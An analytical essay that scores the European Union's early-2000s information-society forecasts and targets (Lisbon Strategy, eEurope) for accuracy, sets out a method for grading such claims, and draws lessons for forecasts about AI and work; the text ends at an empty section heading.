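# Scoring the information society forecasts of the early 2000s, and what the result means for AI labour forecasts

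## The programmes and what they promised

In the years around 2000 the European Union, which then had fifteen member countries, adopted several programmes for becoming an "information society", the policy term for an economy and society reorganised around computers and networks. The best known is the Lisbon Strategy, a ten-year plan that the Union's heads of government agreed in March 2000. It included two internet action plans, eEurope 2002 and eEurope 2005, and their successor, i2010. The politicians and officials behind these programmes put in writing what information and communication technology (ICT, meaning computing, software and telecommunications) would do for jobs, skills, social inclusion and productivity, quite often with a number and a date.

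Those dates have all passed, so the programmes can help us judge forecasts of what artificial intelligence will do to work. Most of those forecasts concern years that have not come yet, and waiting to check them would be slow. The European documents cover much the same ground, with official estimates of the jobs that a fast-spreading technology with uses in nearly every industry would create and the skills it would demand. They were written before anyone knew how far the technology would go, and statistical offices kept collecting many of the figures needed to check them.

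The comparison has limits. These governments wanted the internet to succeed and announced policies alongside predictions of their results, so their statements may be more optimistic than academic forecasts. The internet of 2000 also mainly moved information between people, while current AI systems do some of the work themselves. The record is better evidence of how such forecasts go right or wrong than of how large AI's effect will be.

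### Unemployment in Europe, growth in America

The programmes grew out of concern about unemployment. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000), issued by the heads of government at Lisbon, put the number of Europeans out of work at more than 15 million, despite what it called the "best macro-economic outlook for a generation". It also said that too few women and older people had jobs, and that long-term unemployment remained endemic in parts of the Union. Yet a growing number of information technology jobs were unfilled, so the industry looked like an obvious place to start reducing unemployment.

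The example to follow was the United States, where productivity had surged in the late 1990s. *Facing the challenge* (2004), the report of the High Level Group chaired by Wim Kok, said that the American economy had built on its lead in ICT and begun to outperform "all but the very best" European economies. It said Europe had to respond if it wanted to keep its social model.

Natali (2010), in *The Lisbon Strategy, Europe 2020 and the crisis in between*, summarises the work of economists who blamed the gap on European rigidities: heavy regulation, protected oligopolies and inflexible labour markets. On that reading, Europe had to open its markets and reform its welfare systems as well as adopt computers, which is why many of the promises that followed were conditional. Natali also reports that one of the strategy's architects considered its emphasis more political than economic, because younger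 Europeans took peace for granted and European integration needed a new purpose.

### From a jobs summit to Lisbon, 1997 to 2000

At an employment summit in Luxembourg in November 1997, EU leaders asked the European Commission, the Union's executive, to find out what the new technologies would mean for training and jobs. The Commission responded a year later with *Job opportunities in the Information Society* (1998), which called the prospects bright. Information society industries already employed over 4 million people and had added more than 300,000 jobs between 1995 and 1997, which the report estimated was one in four net new jobs in the Union. There were also some 500,000 vacancies for IT professionals. The report also listed ways in which Europe trailed the United States. ICT firms received 17% of venture capital in Europe in 1997, against 55% in America, and internet call charges were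 on average more than twice as high in Europe. Later documents also combined the promise of a large opportunity with a warning that Europe was about to miss it.

In December 1999 Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, launched eEurope, an initiative in ten areas that included education, transport and health care. Prodi described the changes under way as "the most significant since the Industrial Revolution", according to *Prodi launches 'eEurope' initiative for Europe*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. CORDIS's *eEurope, An Information Society For All, Initiative* said that the new economy had "tremendous potential for growth, employment and inclusion", but that Europe was moving too slowly to exploit it.

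The European Commission's *Strategies for jobs in the Information Society* (2000) followed two months later and contained the most detailed claims about work. National governments had begun to exchange their information society plans in a high-level group after a summit in Vienna at the end of 1998. The Commission drew on those plans to recommend measures, where before it had listed opportunities. Many of the measures had a deadline and an indicator. For instance, every school was to be online by the end of 2002, which would be checked by counting connected schools. The paper also contained forecasts, including one of a growing shortage of IT specialists. Anna Diamantopoulou, the commissioner for employment, called an inclusive knowledge-based economy "the only route to create jobs and growth in Europe", according to Eurofound's *Commission launches jobs strategy for the knowledge economy*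 (2000).

The heads of government met in Lisbon on 23 and 24 March 2000. *Presidency conclusions. Lisbon European Council* (2000), a library record of the meeting from European Sources Online, lists it as the "dot.com" summit. The European Council set the Union the goal of becoming, within ten years, "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world". The leaders wanted to raise the employment rate, the share of people of working age who have a job, from 61% to as close as possible to 70% by 2010, and the rate for women from 51% to more than 60%. They said growth of around 3% a year "should be a realistic prospect" if governments carried out the programme and the wider economy stayed sound. They also called for internet access in all schools by the end of 2001, a year earlier than the Commission had recommended seven weeks before the summit.

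The ink had "scarcely dried", as the High Level Group chaired by Wim Kok later put it, when the stock market bubble in internet and telecom shares burst, but work on the programme continued. At Lisbon the leaders had asked for an internet action plan by June, and they received the Council of the European Union and European Commission's *An Information Society For All* (2000) in time for their next summit, at Feira in Portugal. (The Council of the European Union is the body in which national ministers meet, and is distinct from the European Council.) The plan, called eEurope 2002, aims at a cheaper, faster and more secure internet, investment in people and skills, and wider use of the internet. Each action has a responsible party and a deadline, and all the targets, which CORDIS counted as 64, were meant to be met in 2002.

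The drafters took the analysis of the new economy "as given" and concentrated on what should be done, by whom and when. The reasons for expecting jobs and growth appear only in the earlier papers. The drafters also postponed choosing benchmarks until the end of 2000, some months after they wrote the targets.

### Common targets, no power to compel

The Union could agree on goals like these but often lacked the authority to reach them, because policy on schools, employment and welfare belonged largely to national governments. At Lisbon the European Council therefore adopted what it called the open method of coordination. The Union would set guidelines with timetables and, where appropriate, indicators for comparing member states with the best performers in the world. Each government would turn the guidelines into its own targets and measures, and the other governments would periodically monitor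 and review its progress.

For example, the leaders agreed on a common date for connecting schools to the internet. Each government then had to run its own programme, while the Commission gathered the results and published them side by side. The only penalty for a government that lagged was looking bad next to its neighbours. eEurope 2002 also relied on the Union's ordinary procedure, the "Community method", chiefly for new telecommunications rules. Under that method, the Union passes a law and governments have to put it into effect.

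António Guterres, the Portuguese prime minister, called the open method "a true revolution in our working methods", as Agence Europe reported. Scholars also took it seriously, and Natali sets out two arguments for it. The first is that one country's research or employment policy affects its neighbours, so governments can gain by deciding together. The second is that officials can learn from what worked elsewhere. The High Level Group chaired by Wim Kok was less enthusiastic in 2004, writing that unless member states enter into the spirit of comparing themselves with each other, "little or nothing happens".

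Under this method, a government that signed up to a common target took on no legal duty to meet it. The leaders agreed on the employment target of 70% without adding up national plans, and invited governments to consider setting national targets. A leader could therefore endorse 70% without expecting it to be reached.

Governments also ran their own programmes, and the European Commission collected examples. Germany and Deutsche Telekom were linking 8,000 schools to the internet. France intended to connect all its secondary schools and 40% of its primary schools by 2000, and the United Kingdom all its schools by 2002. Portugal let people set the cost of a home computer against their income tax. By May 2002, when the Commission published its next plan, *eEurope 2005* (2002), most member states had a national plan for the information society, and in the Commission's view eEurope 2002 had inspired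 many of them. The countries then waiting to join the Union had launched a parallel scheme, eEurope+. With so many plans running at once, it is very hard to tell how much of any later change the European programmes caused, but one can still check whether the forecast changes took place.

### Revisions and the end of the strategy, 2002 to 2010

eEurope 2005 moved the emphasis from getting connected to making use of the connection. Connections produce growth only once people turn them into economic activity, the European Commission reasoned, and it made higher productivity an explicit objective. It saw a deadlock in the market for broadband. Investors would not pay for fast networks until there were services to run on them, and they would not pay for advanced services until there were fast networks. Public authorities could help to break it by putting administration, teaching and health services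 online and by buying broadband themselves.

In March 2004 the European Council called for an independent review at the Lisbon strategy's halfway point. Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, chaired the High Level Group that carried it out. The thirteen members included company executives, trade union presidents and economists, and they reported that November. The group acknowledged that critics regarded Lisbon as a product of "the heady optimism of the late 1990s", and it conceded the point as far as people had used the strategy to belittle manufacturing. Its sharpest complaint was that the strategy was too broad: "Lisbon is about everything and thus about nothing." Officials had associated more than a hundred indicators with the strategy, so every country was likely to come first on at least one, which made the comparisons less effective. The group wanted 14 indicators, annual league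 tables and a Commission prepared to "name and shame". It advised against moving the 2010 deadline.

In February 2005 the European Commission, now under José Manuel Barroso, relaunched the strategy with *Working together for growth and jobs* (2005). It blamed the strategy's shortcomings partly on difficult economic conditions and partly on an overloaded agenda, failing coordination and conflicting priorities, and it narrowed the strategy to growth and jobs. It asked each government to draw up a national action programme, submit one progress report instead of many, and appoint a "Mr" or "Ms Lisbon" to take charge.

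The internet plans got their own successor four months later, the European Commission's *i2010* (2005). The Commission proposed a single European market for digital services and media, more investment in ICT research, and an information society open to everyone. By then it attributed a quarter of the Union's economic growth and 40% of its productivity growth to ICT.

The Lisbon Strategy ended in 2010, during an economic crisis, and a new ten-year plan, Europe 2020, replaced it. The European Commission's *Lisbon Strategy evaluation document* (2010) warns that the economic cycle and outside events make the effect of such a strategy hard to assess. It also notes that the Union had grown from 15 countries to 27 since the launch. A percentage "for the EU" in 2000 and another in 2010 may therefore cover different sets of countries, and anyone checking a claim has to decide which set it refers to.

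### Four families of claim

The promises fall into four groups. The first covers connection and inclusion, meaning how many homes, schools and businesses would be online, and whether access would reach people with low incomes, people with disabilities and remote regions. The leaders at Lisbon saw "tremendous potential for reducing social exclusion" but warned in the same paragraph of a risk that the gap between those with access to new knowledge and those without would keep widening. The second group covers employment, both in the whole economy, where the 70% target is the most famous claim, and in ICT itself. The third covers skills, meaning how many specialists employers would need, how many they would fail to find, and how many ordinary workers and teachers would learn to use the technology. The fourth covers productivity and growth, including the prospect of 3% growth a year.

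In the documents, these forecasts form a chain. Cheaper connections would bring people online, people with the right skills would fill the vacancies, and firms that reorganised around the technology would produce more and hire more. Employment would in turn ensure inclusion, since "the best safeguard against social exclusion is a job", as the European Council put it. Scoring each family of forecasts separately shows which links held and which failed. A government can pay for a school's internet connection and count it the next day, but an action plan affects national productivity only through several intermediate steps, so success early in the chain is weak evidence about the later links. Many forecasts about AI and work depend on a similar sequence, from what the systems can do, to how widely firms adopt them, to what happens to employment and output.

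## Finding the claims and fixing the rules for scoring them

Anyone who knows how the internet turned out can make a document from 2000 look wise or foolish by choosing which sentences to quote. To prevent this, a scorer should settle as much as possible before looking up any outcomes. They first choose the documents, extract every statement with a date or a measurable result, and label each one according to what its author was claiming. They then write a resolution rule for each claim, specifying the data series, date, territory and threshold that will decide whether it came true. Once the rules are fixed, they look up each outcome in a source independent of the forecaster and calculate a score.

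*Strategies for jobs in the Information Society*, which the European Commission published in February 2000, is a good document to practise on because it contains many figures, which together show most of the problems such figures can have.

### Choosing documents before outcomes

The forecasts people still quote are a poor sample, because a forecast usually becomes famous by turning out very right or very wrong. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reduced this problem by searching for works published between 1990 and 2000 that forecast warfare in 2020. They kept sources as different as a think-tank report and an adventure novel, but dropped any that lacked a clear time horizon or enough technical detail. They excluded one study for having no time horizon even though they considered its predictions prescient.

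For the same reason, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists when grading predictions in a blog post. All of them did badly, so Luu added some people with better records for contrast, and warned that picking them from memory could bias the comparison. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Arb Research examined Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose fame as science fiction writers did not depend on their predictions coming true.

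For the European programmes, a fair rule would be to score every claim about work, including the dull ones, in all Commission communications and summit conclusions on the information society from 1997 to 2005.

### Extracting and labelling the claims

Researchers disagree about how many vague claims to keep. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) scored documents about international politics and kept nearly every claim, including one that outsiders would not be "a major driver" of violence in Iraq. They let their raters decide whether such a claim was too vague to judge. Kott and Perconti threw out phrases like "growing role of information". Dropping vague claims makes forecasters look more precise than they were, so a scorer who drops them should report how many were dropped.

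Compound claims need to be split so that each part can be scored separately. *Assessing Kurzweil*, an exercise in which volunteers marked the predictions of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, divided the predictions in one book into 172 statements. The Commission's e-commerce forecast also combines two claims, a figure for total sales and a prediction that trade between businesses would make up over 90% of them. A strict marker who scored them together would fail both if either was wrong.

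Each statement then needs one of four labels. A target is a result that a government commits itself to reach by a date, whether or not it expects to. A forecast is what its author expects to happen by a date, and a conditional forecast is what its author expects to happen if some condition holds. Many of the remaining statements are statements of potential, which describe what a technology could do, without a date or a commitment that it will. The verb usually shows which label applies. The Commission wrote that demand "will double" and that a shortage "could reach" a certain size "unless" governments acted. One of its recommendations was "Link every school to the Internet".

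| Claim | Label | Due | Territory and source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all jobs will be in industries that produce IT or use it intensively | Forecast | "In less than 10 years", so by early 2010 | Neither |
| Demand for IT specialists in user industries will double | Forecast | "In the next 3 years", so by early 2003 | Neither |
| E-commerce will grow from $17 billion to about $360 billion | Forecast | 2003 | Europe; eStats |
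| Internet users will double from about 50 million | Forecast | 2003 | Europe; no source |
| Employees with internet access at work will rise from 29 million (28%) to 77 million (70%) | Forecast | 2004 | Neither |
| Employers will be unable to fill about 574,000 jobs for network specialists (the sum of 15 national figures) | Forecast | 2002 | Member states; IDC survey for Cisco |
| The shortage of IT specialists could grow from 500,000 to 1.6 million, unless training and adaptation prevent it | Conditional forecast | 2002 | Western Europe; EITO |
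| Every school will have an internet connection | Target | End of 2002 | Member states |
| All teachers will be "verifiably competent" in information society skills | Target | End of 2002 | Member states |
| Every worker will have the opportunity to become literate in these skills | Target | End of 2003 | Employers and unions |
| All suitable public services will be available electronically | Target | End of 2004 | Member states |
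| As many as one in three people with disabilities could contribute much more to society and the economy | Statement of potential | None | Not stated; a disability group |

The Commission often repeated other people's forecasts. Its figures for the shortage came from the European Information Technology Observatory (EITO), and those for network specialists came from a survey that the market research firm IDC carried out for Cisco, which sells network equipment. The Commission used these numbers to support its policy, so it is fair to score it on them, but a large error may reflect the market research of the time more than the officials' own judgment.

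The broadest claim, about half of all jobs, may also have been borrowed. Eight months earlier, *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (Henry, Cooke and colleagues, 1999), a US Department of Commerce report, forecast that by 2006 almost half of the American workforce would be in industries that were "either major producers or intensive users of information technology products and services". The Commission used the same twelve words. If it copied the sentence, it changed "almost half" to half, moved the date and dropped the reference to the United States.

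A list like this leaves out recommendations that have an indicator but no threshold. For instance, the Commission asked governments to support networks that develop teaching material by the end of 2002. It chose the networks' growth rate as the indicator but didn't say what rate would be enough. The list also leaves out whatever nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions a more serious limitation of their study than the subjectivity of their raters, since failing to foresee a technology can be as harmful as expecting one that never arrives.

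### Whether targets belong in the scoring at all

A serious objection to including the targets is that a target is meant to change behaviour. A minister who calls for every school to be online by the end of 2002 may privately expect 90%, and may ask for 100% because a lower target would produce only 80%. Counting the missing schools as a forecasting error would treat the target as what the minister expected, and would make governments look like worse forecasters than they are. Governments also spend money to hit their targets, whereas most forecasters can do little to affect what they forecast.

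I think the objection is right about what a missed target proves, but it doesn't follow that targets should go unscored.

The share of schools online by a given date measures how well governments delivered. It should stay in a separate column and not be averaged with the forecast results.

A target can also count as a forecast if its author said they expected to reach it, or assumed it in a budget or growth projection. EU leaders at Lisbon called 3% growth "a realistic prospect", which is a conditional forecast because "realistic" is a judgement of likelihood. Their goal of 70% employment is only a target because they made no such statement about it.

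A statement can be scored as a prediction even if its author denies making one. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) discusses a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and then listed a hundred innovations as "very likely" by 2000. Muehlhauser treats the list as predictions, which seems right. The Commission's school target is different because it is an instruction to governments, and its wording expresses no likelihood.

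### Claims protected by a condition

Kott and Perconti removed conditions from forecasts before scoring them. If an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they scored the statement that it would be available by then. This makes every claim scoreable, but it attributes to authors a confidence they may have disclaimed. Lehner and colleagues instead excluded conditional forecasts. That is fairer to the forecaster, but it would remove the forecast of a shortage of 1.6 million specialists, one of the most important claims in the Commission's paper.

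A better approach for policy documents is to check the condition first. The Commission expected the shortage "unless necessary training and adaptation initiatives are undertaken", so the forecast is properly tested only if the training did not happen. If it did happen and no shortage appeared, the Commission may have been right, or there may never have been a shortage to prevent. A scorer can judge whether the condition held by setting a threshold in advance for the Commission's own indicator, the number of places on university-level courses. Finland, for example, planned to increase training places in IT and related fields by 30% by 2002. Any threshold is debatable, so it makes sense to publish the score both with and without the condition.

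The sentence near the start of the paper that begins "If Europe grasps the opportunities presented" promises higher living standards and more fulfilling jobs, but it can't be checked in this way. The Commission didn't say how to tell whether Europe had grasped the opportunities, so if the benefits failed to arrive, a defender could always reply that it hadn't. The promise is therefore a statement of potential. The condition shouldn't extend to the numerical forecasts later in the paper, though, because the Commission stated most of them without conditions.

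People tend to add exceptions for recessions and other shocks to a forecast afterwards. *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes two ways the bureau has dealt with shocks when checking its own ten-year projections. It compares its projections of GDP and unemployment with estimates of what those figures would have been had the economy used its resources fully, and it did not evaluate its 2010–2020 projections because of the pandemic's effect on the 2020 data. Both choices are defensible, but the Commission made no exception for recessions in its forecasts, so a scorer should compare those forecasts with what happened and discuss the downturn separately.

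### Writing the resolution rule

The score for the claim about half of all jobs depends heavily on which industries the scorer counts. Henry and colleagues counted chemicals, railways, wholesale trade, finance, real estate and health services among the heavy users of IT equipment, so a hospital cleaner would count towards the total. By their definition, 44% of the American private workforce was already in IT industries in 1989, and they expected 49% by 2006. A European scorer could easily make the Commission's forecast fail by using a shorter list of industries, or could make it true when it was published by adding retail and education.

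The number of specialists also depends on the definition. Henry and colleagues put the number of "core" IT workers in the United States in 1996 at 1.5 million, or 4.3 million including the people who operate and maintain the equipment. A scorer who takes the starting figure from one definition and the final figure from the other will mistake the difference between definitions for a large rise or fall in employment.

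Statistical offices also change their definitions partway through a forecast period. *Digital Economy 2003* (2003), a later American report, used a new industrial classification throughout. The government had no official list of IT-producing industries, so the report used one based on its authors' judgement. When occupational codes changed, BLS at first compared only the occupations whose old and new codes matched one to one. In its next evaluation, it converted the old codes into the new ones so it could include every occupation. Converting the codes is usually better for a fast-changing field, because the occupations that get new codes may well be the ones the forecast was about.

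Territory is a similar problem. The Commission wrote variously of "Europe", "Western Europe" and the European Union, and the Union grew from 15 members to 27, which raises any count of people. A forecast of 77 million employees with internet access at work would therefore be easier to meet if the countries that joined in 2004 were included. A percentage could rise or fall, depending on whether the new members are above or below the average. The simplest rule is to count only the 15 countries that were members in 2000.

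Even a date can be ambiguous. The Commission's e-commerce chart shows $180 billion for 2002 and $358 billion for 2003, so reading "by 2003" as the start of the year rather than the end would roughly halve the threshold.

A workable rule for internet users might be to score the forecast as true if national household surveys show that at least 100 million people in the 15 member states used the internet in the last three months of 2003. But the starting figure of 50 million may have been based on a different definition of a user. If the survey series goes back to 1999, it is safer to test whether the number of users in that series doubled.

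The outcome data should come from someone with no stake in the forecast, and not from the market researchers who supplied the original figures if there is an alternative. Henry and colleagues warned that private estimates of internet use relied on widely different definitions and methods, and that the firms did not publish their survey questions. Official figures have gaps too. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

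### Grading vague claims

Some claims are too vague for any resolution rule to make precise. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate a reliable forecast must be. The Commission's prediction that the information society would be "a world of greater access to work for all" is no more precise. A scorer can still mark such a claim if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. Otherwise, the verdict is that nobody can tell whether it came true.

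The usual alternative is to have a panel grade the forecasts. As Muehlhauser describes, Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 ("Okay") or better. The experts disagreed most about ambiguously worded items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". A wide spread of grades therefore suggests that the panel is interpreting the wording more than checking the facts.

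Kott and Perconti asked their ten experts a more concrete question. A technology counted as available if a tested prototype existed, if it was on sale, or if someone was using it, even experimentally. The experts could also award partial credit, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". This definition of availability works for weapons, but it would be far too generous for most of the Commission's claims, which concern how many people would use a technology that already existed.

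The choice of pass mark also affects the score. Kott and Perconti's forecasts had an average grade of 0.76, and the share that were at least half true was 0.81. The share rose to 0.89 when they counted every forecast that had pointed to a promising line of research, including some for technologies that did not yet exist.

Timing needs a tolerance too. Fye and colleagues, whose work Kott and Perconti summarise, accepted a forecast if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. That would allow about three years either side for the claim about half of all jobs, and less than one year for the doubling of demand for specialists. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the tolerance depended on wording instead, and volunteers were instructed to be strict about a prediction for 2018 but lenient about one for "around 2018".

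Forecasters tend to score their own predictions generously. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his came true, but Luu checked a list often cited in support of that figure and found that only 7% had. The gap need not mean dishonesty. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that readers may misunderstand what a forecaster meant, and that most misread predictions will look false. Readers can also differ in how charitably they interpret a vague claim. But a forecaster who remembers what they meant will nearly always choose the reading that came true.

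Self-marking is more trustworthy when the rules are public and strict. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes predictions for the following year, marked its 2023 prediction of a training run costing over $1 billion as a miss at the end of the year, although events later overtook it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider's assessment of a well-known essay on the future of AI, states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. This is a good habit for scorers as well as forecasters, particularly when some verdicts are "open" or "too early to grade".

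### Four measures

Most of the Commission's forecasts are quantities, so we can measure the size of their errors. Let B be the value when the forecast was made, F the forecast, A the actual outcome, and N a naive forecast that assumes the earlier level or trend continued.

- **Direction:** correct if A − B and F − B have the same sign.
- **Achieved share:** (A − B) / (F − B)
- **Percentage error:** 100 × (F − A) / A
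- **Gain over the baseline:** 1 − |F − A| / |N − A|

Suppose the number of internet users had risen from 50 million to 80 million (an invented figure), against a forecast of 100 million. The forecast got the direction right. The achieved share is 30/50, or 0.6, because 60% of the expected growth took place. The percentage error is 25%, because the forecast was 25% too high. A baseline of no change would have missed by 30 million and the forecast missed by 20 million, so its gain over the baseline is 1 − 20/30, or 0.33. A gain of 1 is a perfect forecast, and a gain below 0 is worse than the baseline.

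Direction is the weakest of these measures, since hardly anyone in 2000 expected fewer internet users. Percentage error can also make a forecast look too accurate when it predicted little change. If the share of Americans working in IT industries had stayed at 44%, the forecast of 49% would have been only 11% too high, even though none of the expected change had happened. The achieved share would show this, because it would be zero. But the achieved share is unstable when the forecast change is very small, because it is calculated by dividing by that change. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) used a related measure when it reported that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace in the project's scenario.

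The baseline shows whether the forecaster knew anything beyond what simply extending the past trend would have shown. BLS, for example, fits a straight line to the previous ten years of employment in an industry and extends it, and expects its own more elaborate model to do better for most variables. Choosing a baseline is harder for a young technology. The Commission's chart puts European e-commerce at $1 billion in 1997, $5 billion in 1998 and $17 billion in 1999. A straight line through those points reaches about $48 billion in 2003, but repeating the last year's growth rate gives nearly $2.3 trillion. The forecast of $360 billion will look very different against each, so a scorer should choose the baseline before seeing the outcome, or report both.

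Treating the results as independent is also unwise, because the forecasts for internet users, access at work and online trade all depended on how quickly the internet spread. One good guess about that could have made all three correct.

### Why the Brier score does not work here

Researchers who study forecasting often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For n forecasts, the score is (1/n) × Σ(p − o)², where p is the probability and o the outcome. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Forecasters do best by being confident only when they are likely to be right.

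The Commission gave no probabilities, so p has no value. A scorer could invent some, but the score would then depend mostly on the numbers chosen. If the shortage of 1.6 million specialists never appeared, a scorer who took "could reach" to mean a 90% chance would give the Commission an error of 0.81, and one who took it to mean 30% would give it 0.09.

Lehner and colleagues partly solved this problem. They asked several readers what probability each document implied, regardless of what the readers themselves believed, and averaged the answers. Separate raters then decided whether each event had happened, without seeing the original forecast. The readers agreed fairly well on which events the documents presented as more likely, but some gave consistently higher probabilities than others. Among those who read everything, the averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. Open Philanthropy wants to see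 more validation before relying on the method. It would add little for the Commission's paper anyway, because the achieved share and the percentage error already use the numbers the Commission gave.

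## Scoring the promises of internet access and online trade

According to the European Commission's *eEurope 2002 Final Report* (2003), the share of EU households with an internet connection rose from 18.3% in March 2000 to 42.6% in November 2002, and 93% of schools were online by February 2002. The Commission called its action plan "a major success" and wrote that Europe had achieved most of the 64 targets.

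These promises are the easiest in the record to check, because they concern connections, websites, users and sales, which people were already counting at the time. Even so, whether a promise was kept often depends on the standard used. For example, every EU government had its basic services online by the end of 2002 under one reasonable standard, but under another, fewer than half of those services were online a year later.

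### What the 64 targets asked for

None of the 64 targets mentioned household connections. In its *eEurope Benchmarking Report* (2002), the European Commission explained that it had assumed the targets would serve the plan's central objectives by leading more people to get connected and eventually use the internet. The plan therefore needs two scores, one for whether governments and EU institutions did what they had listed and one for whether the internet spread as they hoped.

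Most of the 64 targets that the Council of the European Union and European Commission drew up in June 2000 are tasks for officials. About 20 are laws, standards and regulatory decisions, such as adopting new telecommunications directives. Roughly 18 more are plans, funding and promotion, such as encouraging public bodies to use open source software. Another 22 or so are for things to be built or supplied, such as internet access for schools, training places and an online marketplace for government purchasing. Two concern prices. The last two are about what people would be able to do. Pupils were to have "the possibility" of becoming digitally literate before they left school, and workers were to have "the chance". Another reader might sort the first three groups differently, but would struggle to find many more targets about what people would be able to do.

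Some targets were more demanding in the European Commission's draft of May 2000, three weeks before the final plan. The draft asked for a 50% increase in information technology training places, which the final plan changed to a significant increase. The draft also required all pupils to be digitally literate by the time they left school and to have internet access in their own classrooms by the end of 2002. The final plan dropped the classroom requirement and asked only for "convenient" access. These changes made the targets harder to score. A 20% increase in training places would have missed the draft target, but a scorer could not say that it missed the final one.

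### How the Commission marked its own work

Commission staff assessed each target in a separate paper, *eEurope 2002* (2003), and found that 43 had been achieved in full, 15 were late or only partly achieved, and 6 could not be fully evaluated. These numbers appear in a footnote to *eEurope 2002 Final Report* (2003), an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other interest groups in the EU.

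So "most" meant 67% of the targets. Leaving out the six unclear targets raises the score to 74%, and also giving half a point for each target met late or in part raises it to 87%. All three scores are defensible, but the Commission's main report included none of them.

The scoring was lenient in places. The June 2000 plan required internet access in all schools by the end of 2001. The Commission's benchmarking report of February 2002 kept that date and described the target as "all but achieved", based on a figure of just over 80% from May 2001. The final report, a year later, gave the deadline as the end of 2002 and cited the 93% measured in February 2002 as a sign that most countries were on track. The governments had narrowly missed the original deadline. The later date had already appeared in the Commission's jobs paper of February 2000, but a forecaster who moved a deadline like this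 would be marked wrong.

Lenient marking probably changed the total only slightly. If the staff counted both the schools target and the target for online public services as achieved, and a stricter marker failed both, the score would fall from 67% to 64%. The choice of targets mattered far more, because officials had mostly promised things they controlled. They were also fairly candid about some failures. For instance, one target was only to "work towards" more competition on local telephone lines. A regulation forcing telephone companies to open those lines to competitors had been in force since January 2001, but the Commission reported that governments were applying it unevenly and that progress was slow.

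The European Economic and Social Committee agreed that the plan had largely achieved its objectives, but judged the results on stimulating internet use "unsatisfactory" and asked for more objective benchmarking. It also considered the Commission's failure to report the programme's cost a major omission, which left no way to tell whether the achievements had been worth the money.

While the plan was still running, the Spanish government observed in a questionnaire for ministers that it wasn't clear whether some of the 64 targets had been met, and that it was impossible to keep public and political attention on so many. Times Higher Education published the questionnaire as *Reflection on a future eEurope Action Plan* (2002).

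### Services offered and services used

Whether the target for online government was met depends heavily on the resolution rule. The plan called for "generalised electronic access to main basic public services" by the end of 2002 or 2003, but defined none of those words. National ministers later agreed on a list of 20 services, 12 for citizens and 8 for businesses, and the Commission had surveyors check some 10,000 public bodies. The surveyors gave a service 25% if its web page only provided information, 50% if it offered a form to download, 75% if it allowed two-way interaction, and 100% if people could complete the whole procedure online.

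| Rule for being "online" | Starting level | Later level | Achieved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member state offers all 20 services at least in part | Not reported | All 15 states, October 2002 | 1 |
| Average score on the scale reaches 100% | 45%, October 2001 | 60%, October 2002 | 0.27 |
| All 20 services can be completed online | 17%, October 2001 | 43%, October 2003 | 0.31 |

The last row uses figures from the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2004)108* (2004). The two lower achieved shares slightly understate progress, because they start sixteen months into the plan and leave out anything governments had done before then. Even a generous allowance for that wouldn't bring them close to 1.

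The Commission used the first rule when it reported that basic services were online. This reading is defensible, since the plan promised access and not complete transactions. But it counts a tax office as online even if its website only explains how to file a paper return.

Few people used the services for much more than reading. By late 2001 nearly half of European internet users had visited a government site, but fewer than 10% had submitted a form through one. Only about half of people over 15 were online, so fewer than one in twenty of that age group had submitted a government form online.

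Schools and doctors' surgeries followed the same pattern. In May 2001 more than a tenth of connected schools used the internet only for administration, and their pupils had no access to it. By the following February 93% of schools were connected, but if that proportion still held, pupils could get online in only about 84%. There were 17 pupils to each connected computer, down from 25 the year before. In 2002, 78% of family doctors had an internet connection, up from 48% two years earlier, but only about 2% let patients book appointments online.

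### Country by country

Several governments had promised to widen access in their own countries, and France and Britain planned to connect schools. Only a national count of schools could show whether either country kept its promise, because the 93% figure is a European average. The country figures for homes and public services are more useful because they allow every government to be judged by the same standard.

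| Country | Households connected, November 2002 | Average score for public services, October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 57% | Above 75% |
| Finland | 55% | Above 75% |
| Luxembourg | 54% | Below 50% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 50–75% |
| Germany | 46% | Below 50% |
| France | 36% | 50–75% |
| Spain | 31% | 50–75% |
| Greece | 14% | 50–75% |

Governments could evidently put services online whether or not their citizens had internet access. Greece scored higher than Germany for its online public services, although German households were three times as likely to have an internet connection. One reason for Germany's low score may be that many of its services are local. The Commission found that services run by a single central office, such as income tax, were much further along than those that depended on hundreds of town halls, where a few advanced councils could not make up for the many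 that had not started.

A year before these surveys, the spread had been even wider. *eEurope*, a summary of the benchmarking results in Times Higher Education, put Ireland at almost 70% and Luxembourg at under 20%, against a target of 100% by the end of 2002. Ireland was therefore most of the way to the target before the plan's final year. A country can score high at the deadline because it started high, so the achieved share is a better measure of what a government did than its final rank.

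### The evaluation of eEurope 2005

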